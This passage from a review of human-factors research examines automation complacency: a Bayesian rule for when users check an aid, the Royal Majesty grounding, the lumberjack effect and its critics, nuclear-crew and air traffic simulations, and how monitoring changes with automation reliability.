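A real user does not know *p* and has to estimate it from experience. The simplest assumption is that the user starts by regarding every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* cases without an error, each possible rate *p* has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance of *n* error-free cases at that rate. The user's estimate is the weighted average of all the rates, 1/(*n* + 2), which starts at a half and falls to a third after one error-free case and a quarter after two.

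After 17 clean cases, the estimate is 1/19, or 5.3 percent, and the person in the example should still check the next case. After 18, it is 1/20, or 5 percent, and they should stop. In general, they stop once *n* reaches *d* × *L*/*c* − 2, so people with more to lose keep checking longer. The table keeps *d* at 0.97 and *c* at 5.

| Loss from a missed error | Error rate above which a check pays | Clean cases before checking stops |
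|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0 |
| 100 | 5.2% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 192 |
| 10,000 | 0.052% | 1,938 |

A person who has stopped checking will miss the next error, even if they are not bored or distracted. This is the first half of the first-failure effect.

The other half depends on whether errors eventually come to light. Suppose they do because the damage is obvious afterwards. If the first error occurs at case 25, the estimate rises to 2/27, or 7.4 percent, and the person starts checking again. If they find no more errors, they stop after 12 cases. A second error during those 12 cases would have a 97 percent chance of being caught, so an experimenter would see the person miss the first failure and catch the second, although the person followed the same rule throughout. But if the first error occurs at case 40, the estimate rises only to 2/42, or 4.8 percent, which is still below the threshold,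 so the person does not resume checking.

If errors are silent, a person who stops checking also stops learning how reliable the aid is. Their estimate of the error rate should then stay at 5 percent, even if the aid gets much worse. Some people will also stop too early by chance. An aid that is wrong in 12 percent of cases has about a one in ten chance of getting the first 18 right. Its user will then stop checking an aid that they ought to check every time, and may never find out. A less careful user might count every case without an obvious problem as a success. After 200 of these, they would put the error rate at about 0.5 percent, mostly from cases they never checked. This is very close to the learned carelessness that Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

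The rule also counts only a check's value on the present case. A check can also reveal that the aid is less reliable than it seemed. After 18 clean cases, one more check costs 0.15 more than it saves on average. But it has a 4.85 percent chance of revealing an error, which would raise the estimated error rate to 9.5 percent and make a check on the following case worth 4.24 more than its cost. That possibility is worth about 0.21, which exceeds the 0.15 loss, so the extra check is worthwhile even if only one more case follows. Somebody with hundreds of cases ahead should keep checking well past 18. If the aid might deteriorate, they should probably keep making occasional spot checks indefinitely.

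The rule also doesn't excuse every failure to check. The Royal Majesty's GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, or about 1,280 days. If each day counts as one case without a failure, the estimated chance of a failure on any given day is about 1 in 1,280. With a loss of $7 million and the same 97 percent chance of detection, one comparison a day between GPS and Loran-C would have been worth about $5,300. Even if only one undetected failure in a hundred led to a grounding, the comparison would have been worth $53, and it would presumably have taken an officer only a few minutes. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that the officers should have made regular comparisons despite the receiver's record.

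### How people learn an aid's reliability

The estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) gives every past case the same weight, however long ago it happened. People do not seem to do this. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models of learning, using data from 240 students in three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each ship they found out whether the aid had been right, then estimated the probability that it would be right about the next one. The aid's overall reliability ranged from 30 to 95 percent, and in seven of the eight conditions its reliability changed without warning.

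On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but never quite caught up with it. The most recent case had a large effect on their estimates, which a model that weights all cases equally cannot reproduce. Among the students for whom one model clearly fitted best, the equal-weight model was the best fit for only 0 to 9 percent, depending on the condition.

The model that did best overall, in seven of the eight conditions, assumes that people keep two running estimates. After each case, both move part of the way towards the outcome, one slowly and the other quickly. People normally use the slow estimate, but they switch to the fast one when the gap between the two is large enough to suggest that something has changed.

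In the condition where reliability stayed at 75 percent, the slow estimate moved an average of 1 percent of the way towards each outcome and the fast one 44 percent. People switched from the slow estimate to the fast one when the two differed by more than 31 percentage points on average. Suppose both estimates are at 75 percent and the aid makes a mistake. The slow estimate drops to 74 percent and the fast one to 42 percent, a gap of 32 points, so the person reports 42 percent. If the aid gets the next case right, the fast estimate climbs to about 67 percent, the gap narrows to about 7 points, and the person goes back to the slow estimate of about 74 percent, having severely doubted the aid for only one case.

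This is only partly irrational. If an aid's reliability can change, recent cases are better evidence than old ones, and a person who weighted them all equally would be slow to notice that the aid had got worse. But in the example's condition, the aid's reliability had not changed, so the sudden doubt was a mistake. Strickland and colleagues also found large differences between people. Among the students with a clear best model, 7 to 47 percent, depending on the condition, were best described as not learning at all.

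A slow learner would take longer to stop checking than the ideal learner. In the first of the three experiments, the students whose aid began at 90 percent reliability had an average starting estimate of 78 percent, and their slow estimate moved 3 percent of the way towards each outcome. Someone who learned this way and followed the checking rule with a threshold of 5.2 percent would stop checking after 48 cases in a row without an error, instead of 18, and would still miss the first error after that.

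That figure is an extrapolation, and the experiments differ from ordinary use of a reliable aid. The students learned after every ship whether the aid had been right. People outside the laboratory often learn this only if they check, so they get less evidence as they grow more confident. The students also reported what they believed about the aid, which may not predict how often they would check it. Even the most reliable aid in these experiments was wrong once in 20 cases, which gave the students far more failures to learn from than an aid that is wrong once in 10,000.

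### The best strategy in the standard task

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment and tracked participants' eyes, which allows a more direct test. They had 24 participants in four groups of six. Those whose automation stayed at the higher reliability level, catching 87.5 percent of malfunctions, had the lowest detection rate and went longest between looks at the gauges.

Participants whose automation stayed at the lower reliability level, catching 56.25 percent of malfunctions, monitored the gauges and detected failures about as well as those with variable automation. The rational view predicts this, since they had good reason to watch closely. In 1993 the corresponding group had done about as badly as the people with highly reliable automation, which is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that a difference in procedure caused the discrepancy,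 but they could not identify it. With six people in a group, chance could also have played a part.

When variable automation was working at its higher level, people using it faced the same number of failures as the constant-high group but caught more of them. The rational view can also explain this result, because these people had already learned that the automation sometimes missed nearly half the malfunctions, and nobody told them which kind of block they were in.

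In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson set a standard for judging whether people monitored automation too seldom. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the three tasks and calculated which way had the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to their earlier data, the people with constant, highly reliable automation had a higher penalty than the others. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency.

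A simplified calculation shows how the best strategy can be the same at different levels of reliability. At the higher level, the automation misses two malfunctions every 10 minutes, and each is visible for 10 seconds. A malfunction is therefore visible for 20 seconds out of 600, so a look has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. At the lower level, the automation misses seven, and the chance is 7 in 60. Each extra look is as useful as the last until the operator is looking every 10 seconds, after which more looks would only find the same malfunctions again. The best policy is therefore either to look every 10 seconds or not to look at all. If missing a malfunction is as bad as the effort of 40 looks, the operator should look every 10 seconds at both levels. If it is as bad as the effort of 20 looks, as in the worked example above, the operator should look every 10 seconds at the lower level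 and ignore the gauges at the higher one.

The model's results support the rational view less than Bagheri and Jamieson's conclusion suggests. If the best strategy was the same for everyone, people with highly reliable automation had no good reason to look less often than the others. By Moray and Inagaki's proposed test, they were probably undersampling, at least early on.

The case against complacency as an explanation therefore rests on timing. In the constant-high group, the average gap between looks grew during the first three 10-minute blocks and then shrank towards that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that complacency should develop after long exposure to reliable automation, whereas this pattern faded. But Parasuraman's group had found that the difference in detection appeared after about 20 minutes, so an early lapse is consistent with their account. People can also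 be complacent for half an hour and then correct themselves. Bagheri and Jamieson also noted that the change in looking was not matched by a change in detection. A supporter of the attention view might conclude that people had begun to look at the gauges more often again without taking in what they saw, although groups of six are too small to establish this.

### Costs that the rule leaves out

The calculation for the standard task also depends heavily on how many looks a missed malfunction is worth, which nobody has measured. Participants were told only that the three tasks were equally important. Ignoring the gauges is a serious mistake if a miss is worth 40 looks, but optimal if it is worth 20. In real work this value is even harder to establish, because the worst losses are rare and a check often takes time from several other tasks. An analyst who is free to choose the value can usually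 find one that makes a given rate of checking look optimal.

The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss from a missed error. Suppose the total loss is 100 but the checker's share is only 10. As the first row of the table shows, that person should check only if the aid is wrong more than 52 percent of the time, and on a uniform prior they will never check. Macrosynergy reports the same effect in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, where inattention to rare events gets worse if managers have only limited liability for the losses. It can therefore be rational for an officer to check far less than would be best for the passengers. In that case the remedy would be to change the officer's incentives, and urging the officer to be more vigilant would probably do little good.

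People also act on the risk they perceive, which Innes-Jones stresses can be very different from the actual risk. She cites research by Dillon and Tinsley, who found that managers who had been through a near miss tended to think the hazard less likely afterwards, and made riskier decisions than managers who had not. A near miss shows that something went wrong, so a person following the checking rule would normally raise their estimate of *p*. These managers seem to have counted it as a success because nobody got hurt. Safety equipment can have a similar effect, since a worker who wears a harness may feel free to take more risks. That response could be rational if the harness reduces the loss by as much as the worker thinks.

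The near-perfect detection in 1993, when people had only the gauges to watch, is the strongest evidence for the attention view, but it is also compatible with the rational view. People with nothing else to do give up almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so under the checking rule they should look all the time. An experimenter could tell the two views apart by keeping the tasks the same and paying people more for each failure they caught. If people had been checking less because it was rational, they should soon look more often. If neglecting the gauges had become a habit, or they had learned not to respond, the extra money should help less or take longer to work.

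The rational view is less able to explain why people miss failures while looking straight at the display, as they did when Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking task. Sampling theory counts looks and assumes that people take in the reading each time. With the gauges already in view, looking should have taken almost no effort, and people should have caught almost every failure. Moray and Inagaki's supporters could answer that attention is the scarce resource, and that checking uses it even when the eyes do not move. This is plausible, but it gives up the main practical advantage of their approach, which is that an eye tracker can count looks. If checking depends on attention that nobody can observe directly, it is much harder to show that anyone has checked less than they should.

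## The view that laboratory complacency does not explain skilled work

Most of the experiments behind the attention view and the rational view used students who had just learned a simple task. Some researchers doubt that either view explains what goes wrong on a ship's bridge or in a cockpit. Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, object to the concept of complacency because they think it relabels an accident without explaining it. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, argue that nobody has shown that results from simple tasks hold for qualified operators.

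### Whether "complacency" explains anything

*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) makes three complaints about complacency and similar terms. First, people define complacency by substituting another word, such as overconfidence, that is no easier to measure. Second, the idea is very hard to prove wrong, since an investigator can call an officer complacent whether or not the officer looked at the GPS screen. Third, researchers take the term from a narrow laboratory task and apply it to many kinds of accidents.

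An investigator can easily reason in a circle, explaining that the officer missed the failure because he was complacent, then citing the missed failure as evidence that he was complacent. Dekker has since complained that investigators and courts treat terms such as "complacency" as causes and use them to accuse people.

The label "complacency" can reveal little about an accident. On February 28, 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 landed too fast in New York and ran off the end of the runway. MITRE's table of accidents records only that there were minor injuries and that investigators cited complacency and over-reliance on automatic systems. But the autothrottle, which was supposed to control the aircraft's speed, had a history of recent malfunctions, so a long record of faultless service can't explain why the crew relied on it.

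In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker and his colleagues had attacked: mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. They cited many experiments in which researchers had measured these concepts through behaviour, physiology and ratings. Because these measures are separate from how well a person performs, a researcher can find good awareness alongside poor performance, or the reverse, so it is not circular to explain performance by awareness.

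The attention view passes much the same test, although the reply did not defend complacency itself. The gauges-only experiment of 1993 could have refuted that view, and eye tracking of air traffic controllers measured their checking separately from their misses. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is therefore much stronger against accident reports, which seldom contain such evidence, than against the better experiments.

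### The lumberjack claim

Jamieson and Skraaning mainly dispute the claim that a higher degree of automation helps people more when the automation works and hurts them more when it fails. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does. Wickens named the claim after the lumberjack's observation that the bigger the tree, the harder it falls.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates degrees of automation with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. A simple version displays all nearby aircraft, and a more selective one displays only the most threatening. A more automated version suggests manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left, and the most automated version chooses one and may carry it out. According to Wickens, pilots using the last version might cope badly when it fails because they look less at the traffic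 and remember less about a situation in which they have not chosen any actions. Their manual skills may also decline after long use.

Wickens and his colleagues tested the claim with a simulated robotic arm, which people had to steer to a target without hitting anything. Some worked by hand, some had a line on the screen showing the best path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly through several hours of practice and six more trials. On the seventh trial it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot performed best while it worked and worst when it failed. The line alone improved routine performance and did little harm when it was wrong, which suggests that a designer can get some of the benefit of automation without most of the risk.

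In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means people did better with every step up in automation, and −1 means they did worse with every step up.

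| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack claim, though the last three correlations are fairly weak. Onnasch and her colleagues also looked at six experiments in which the more automated system chose or recommended actions and the less automated one only helped people understand the situation. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and the team concluded that this is the most dangerous boundary to cross. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory and had people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant, so the correlation is weak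 support for a general rule about design.

The method also discards the size of each effect. The team gave two systems different ranks only if the difference was statistically significant. An experiment comparing two systems therefore scores −1 if people did significantly worse with the more automated one and 0 if the difference was not significant. The team chose this method because few of the original papers had reported effect sizes. The method can exaggerate a small but reliable difference or hide a large one in a small experiment.

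### Who took part in the experiments

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examined the other four and found little sign of the predicted pattern. One tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and their routine performance got worse with more automation. Another tested active-duty personnel on a futuristic task and found no effect. The last two tested professionals on tasks closer to their own work. Airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, and the degree of automation made no significant difference for air traffic controllers.

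Only the experiment with the controllers, by Metzger and Parasuraman, had measured performance after a failure. Controllers in that study tended to miss a conflict that their aid had also missed. The meta-analysis counted the difference as a tie, so the study scored zero. The 2014 meta-analysis therefore contained no statistically reliable evidence that a failure harms experts' performance more when the degree of automation is higher, but a single relevant experiment could hardly have shown that it doesn't.

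Jamieson and Skraaning think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can predict how their operators will behave by adding detail to a model built on simple tasks. They also doubt that designers can always determine a system's degree of automation. Several airlines defined fixed levels of automation for pilots, but dropped these policies after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that cannot be ranked from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

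Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes a similar problem in a 1998 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Plant experts had designed six realistic scenarios and classified each as having a high or low level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm these classifications by counting how often and for how long the automatic devices were active, they could justify almost any answer, depending on which devices they counted and how. In real work, the amount of automation seems to depend heavily on what is happening in the plant. This is a reasonable objection to rating a whole control room on a single scale, but a much weaker objection to comparing two versions of the same tool.

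### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack claim using data from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a nuclear plant. The Halden project had collected the data in a 2002 experiment run for other purposes. Eight crews of three used a computerised system that guides operators through written procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with progressively more automation.

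The crews began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which they opened and closed 16 small valves over about 30 minutes. One of these valves failed, which left a larger relief valve stuck open. The crews were supposed to notice this and close a separate block valve. The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both events activated the relief system again, so the crews had to deal with the stuck valve while other things were going wrong. The four versions of the scenario used different valves and disturbances, and the experimenters assigned them at random to the four conditions.

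The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the failure or how much workload they reported. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack claim predicts. The overall comparison of the four conditions was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), but a test for a steady upward trend gave a clearer result (p = 0.01).

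The operators' own opinions suggested the opposite. As the automation did more, they thought that they and the automation worked together less well, and they reported more of the difficulties people have when they are out of the loop. These effects were clearly significant, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because the operators may simply have disliked the new automation or not been used to it.

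### Whether it was a proper test

In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important was that a valve had failed, not the automated procedure system that helped the crew deal with such faults. More help from a working system should not make people worse at handling a broken valve, and might well make them better.

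Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the procedure system could not go on to its next step while the valve was stuck, so the crew did lose its help. In many real accidents, too, the automation is intact but something it depends on has broken. Both points are fair, but the experiment is a poor test of complacency. A procedure that stops partway is a strong hint to the crew that something is wrong. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty kept supplying positions after it lost the satellite signal, which made its failure much easier to miss.

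The measure of situation awareness was also unusual. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight plant parameters, and the researchers checked whether these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that this tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve came up throughout the scenario, so the operators had to keep it in mind. They had also wanted to avoid interrupting the crews with questions. Even so, the ratings are weak evidence of what the operators knew when the valve first stuck, which is when awareness would have helped them most.

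Eight crews is also a small sample. A simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews has the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Smaller effects could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect, though that figure depends on the assumed size of the effect.

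The remaining two objections were that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' opinions too readily and had not measured routine performance. Without a routine measure, the study could test only whether more automation makes failures worse, not whether that harm comes with better routine performance. Another problem, which concerns complacency in particular, is that every crew met a stuck relief valve in all four conditions, so they can hardly have been surprised by it after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that some crews still failed to find the solution or applied it late, but crews can struggle even with a problem they expect.

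The nuclear study is good evidence that more procedure automation did not greatly harm these crews' handling of a stuck valve. It provides very little evidence on whether experts miss the silent failure of a system they have come to depend on. Wickens and his colleagues had not shown that experts do either, and they acknowledged that the question remained open for complex work.

Other studies from the Halden project do not settle the question. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In a 2002 experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made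 routine work more efficient but had no effect on how people handled failures. Only the gain in routine work fits the lumberjack claim. However, most participants in the 2002 experiment were engineers working alone, though a summary in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators.

### Professionals who did follow the machine

Professionals sometimes rely on automation that is wrong. Pilots did so in the standard flight simulation, though less than nonpilots. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gathered more realistic evidence by using simulated engine fires to study how pilots respond to advice.

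In one experiment, pilots had to decide which engine to shut down, and an electronic checklist recommended the wrong one. Of the pilots using it, 75 percent followed the recommendation, while 25 percent of those using a paper checklist made the same mistake. The result is strong because the paper group shows that the situation was confusing even without automation, and that the electronic checklist made errors much more common.

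In a later experiment, pilots of modern airliners received a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed nothing wrong with the engine. All of them shut the engine down. Some later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there, so they may have thought they had checked the warning when they hadn't.

The unanimous result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while a fire that the crew ignores may destroy the aircraft. By the checking rule in the previous section, a pilot who has to act fast may be right to shut down the engine even if the warning is probably false. The false memories are better evidence of bias, since weighing the risks cannot justify remembering signs that never appeared.

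Mosier's pilots made commission errors, whereas most laboratory work on complacency concerns omission errors. The engine-fire results therefore show that trained pilots can accept an aid's output without checking it adequately, but not that airline pilots would miss gauge failures in the pattern found in 1993. They also do not show how much better or worse the same pilots would have done with less automation. In a NASA experiment, the level of automation made no significant difference to how accurately pilots diagnosed failures.

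Wickens describes a study that comes closer to the laboratory pattern. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience worked through several blocks of traffic with an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was always right until it recommended a move that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts when this happened. Half of them had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, which removed much of the loss. This is evidence that experience does not fully protect people from a rare bad recommendation. But nobody in the study used a lower-degree aid that failed, so it does not test the lumberjack claim's comparison between degrees of automation.

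Observations of railway signallers suggest that experts may rely on automation for different reasons than students do. *Understanding Is Key* combined questionnaires with observation of signallers using a real automated system at work. Signallers who often intervened differed from the others mainly in how well they understood the automation, not in how reliable or competent they thought it was. Those who understood it better were more willing to leave it unmonitored. This could be good judgement, if they knew which situations it handled well, or complacency that their understanding only seemed to justify. Observation alone cannot distinguish the two when there are no failures to catch.

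In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. compared three levels of automation in simulated rail signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even when traffic was disrupted, and performance varied least from person to person when automation was highest. The disruptions were problems in the railway, not errors by the automation, so the experiment mainly supports the first half of the lumberjack claim.

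### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the stuck valve led to a wider debate. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define failure either too narrowly, as a sudden and unexplained loss of function, or too broadly, as anything the automation does that its user did not expect. They proposed three main categories of failure. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure comes from the automation's connections to other things, as when a broken sensor feeds it false data. An interaction breakdown happens when people cannot tell what the automation is doing, perhaps because the display does not make its current mode clear.

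Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, shows why the categories might matter. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut the engine power, as it was designed to do just before landing. Under a narrow definition, the throttle had not failed, but for the pilots it had plainly done the wrong thing. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's autopilot steered accurately by a position that was wrong.

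Experiments seldom reproduce such events. Kanaan and Donmez applied the new categories to 93 failure events from a review of 164 studies of automated driving. The great majority involved interaction breakdowns, usually hidden or unexpected modes, and only two studies had used a systemic failure. This partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson, who had suspected that experimenters relied almost entirely on sudden, unexplained losses of function. But it supports their complaint that researchers test a narrow range of failures.

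Experiments with scripted faults can underestimate or overestimate how well skilled operators handle failures. Experimenters usually make the automation fail a fixed number of times at random moments, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Experienced operators often know when failures are more likely. A ship's officer may know that the radar is less dependable in heavy rain, and can watch it more closely then. Random failures remove that advantage and may make experts look worse than they are. But a real failure may set off several alarms at once or leave every instrument looking normal, and either could be harder to handle than a single obvious fault in a quiet session.

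Other researchers questioned whether the field needed a classification of failures. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, saw limits to the concept of automation failure as researchers draw the boundaries of the system more widely, and favoured allowing several definitions. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to study how whole groups of people and machines respond to failures. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argued that the main job of human-factors specialists is to make displays show what the automation is doing, whether it has broken or is working as designed.

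Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the three kinds of failure, so for now the categories are mainly useful as a list of things to test. If nearly all the evidence on complacency comes from a few kinds of staged fault, even a consistent laboratory result might not hold for the failures that cause accidents.

### When the highlighting fails

Two air traffic simulations from 2025 show how much can depend on which part of the automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied how well people take over when automation leaves a task undone. They had 204 undergraduates watch for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For half, lower-degree automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For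 the rest, higher-degree automation resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six.

Students with the lower-degree automation resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack claim predicts. Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students about their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. Students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed after reporting more workload or fatigue than was usual for them, but resolved more after reporting more trust than usual. This fits poorly with the idea that rising trust makes people careless, although an earlier experiment by the same group had found that students responded more slowly after their trust rose.

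In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a similar task but made the automation fail only once. Some participants had only the highlighting, some had only the automatic conflict resolver, and the rest had both. The table compares how many people in each group missed the failure, with the resolver-only group as the baseline.

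| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Reliable highlighting helped people notice that the resolver had failed, 23.6 seconds faster than people with the resolver alone. The 8-point reduction in misses is modest, about four people out of 48 if the four groups were of equal size. The 42-point increase is far larger. Bowden and colleagues think participants had relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. If so, an aircraft that was not highlighted would have seemed safe.

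This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the lumberjack claim, because people missed the failure far more often when the lower-degree automation failed than when the higher-degree automation did. Highlighting leaves every decision to the person, but it can still control what they notice, and people can't make a decision about a pair of aircraft they never look at. A single scale from less automation to more doesn't capture this effect.

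The two experiments seem to disagree about whether lower-degree automation is safer, but they measured different things. Griffiths's students were faster at resolving the conflicts they dealt with, while Bowden's main result concerns people who never noticed the conflict. Griffiths's students also met six failures, so they could learn that the highlighting was not always complete, whereas Bowden's participants met only one.

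None of the participants in either experiment was a working air traffic controller. Controllers have years of practice at judging whether two aircraft will come too close, which might lead them to check aircraft that the automation has not highlighted. But years of daily use might also make them depend on the highlighting, and an experiment with newcomers cannot show which effect would be stronger.

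## Whether people miss more failures as reliability rises

In most experiments that compare levels of reliability, people miss a larger share of failures when the automation is more reliable. There are exceptions, and few of the experiments can show why the share rises. More reliable automation also fails less often, so people may miss fewer failures in total even if they monitor it less well.

### Experiments that compare levels of reliability

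Some of the best evidence comes from the two studies in Bailey's dissertation, published as *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007). People monitored less well as reliability went up, and levels of reliability that Bailey and Scerbo called realistic "severely impaired" their monitoring. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain this, because people got worse with experience.

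Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a larger experiment in the flight simulation that Indramani Singh had helped to develop in the early 1990s. After 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, 120 people who had no pilot training used it at low, moderate or high reliability. Constant high reliability increased complacency. It also made the workload that people reported fall from the first test session to the last. If people were missing failures because they had too much to do, they should not have felt their work getting easier. The result fits better with the possibility that they were putting in less effort.

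Two smaller experiments had similar results. In Bagheri and Jamieson's repeat of the 1993 experiment, the group with constantly high reliability was the worst at detecting failures. May and colleagues also varied reliability in a separate 1993 study. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a newer complacency questionnaire, reports that people in that study caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still did worse than people who monitored without automation.

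The best-known experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, is the exception. It found no significant difference in missed failures between the higher and lower levels of constant reliability. This is weak evidence that the level of reliability makes no difference, because a study with 40 participants divided among several conditions could easily miss a moderate effect. It is more likely that the 1993 study missed an effect than that all the later experiments found one by chance.

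The evidence is less consistent for people who receive advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and displayed some of its reasoning. The information behind its advice was accurate on 65 percent of missions for some participants and 90 percent for others. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected a wrong recommendation.

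Gegoff and colleagues did find a difference among participants who saw a more detailed account of the aid's calculations. They rejected 76 percent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65 percent from the more reliable one. With the less detailed display, reliability made no difference. However, the test of whether the two displays produced different effects was not significant (p = 0.12), so these results don't establish that detailed explanations make people careless with a good aid. The more reliable aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and its recommendation was still right on some of those, so each person's score with that aid depended on a few decisions.

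### How much people check

Experiments that record whether people check the automation show more directly how they respond to reliability. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people did another task while an aid monitored for a signal and either raised an alarm or stayed silent. In some, people could look at the underlying information before deciding whether to believe the aid.

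Schuler found that for each percentage point rise in the share of silences that were correct, people accepted a silence without checking about 0.9 points more often and checked it about 0.9 points less often. For each point rise in the share of correct alarms, they accepted an alarm without checking 0.74 points more often and checked it 0.52 points less often. The figures on checking are much less certain than those on acceptance, because they come from only two studies of silences and three of alarms.

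Small changes in reliability may matter most when reliability is already high. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which lowering the accuracy of alarms from 90 to 70 percent reduced unchecked acceptance by roughly 25 percent. Lowering the accuracy of silences from 98 to 93 percent had about the same effect. If people are this sensitive to silent failures they know about, they could check an aid much less when the accuracy of its silences improves from 93 to 98 percent.

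People can also check too much, or overrule an aid too readily. According to the summary of research on diagnostic aids in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people depend more on an aid as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement warrants. They can still miss most of the aid's errors. Suppose an aid that answers yes or no is right in 96 cases out of 100, and its user overrules 8 of the correct answers and catches 1 of the 4 errors. The user ends up with 89 correct answers, 7 fewer than if they had accepted everything, and still misses 3 of the 4 errors.

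### Three displays side by side

The experiments above mostly gave each person one level of reliability, but real operators often watch several systems of differing quality. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent.

People detected about the same share of failures on all three displays. They did worse when the workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly among the displays throughout the experiment. If each display handled the same number of cases, the least reliable display had six times as many failures as the most reliable one, so a person trying to catch as many failures as possible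 should have watched it more.

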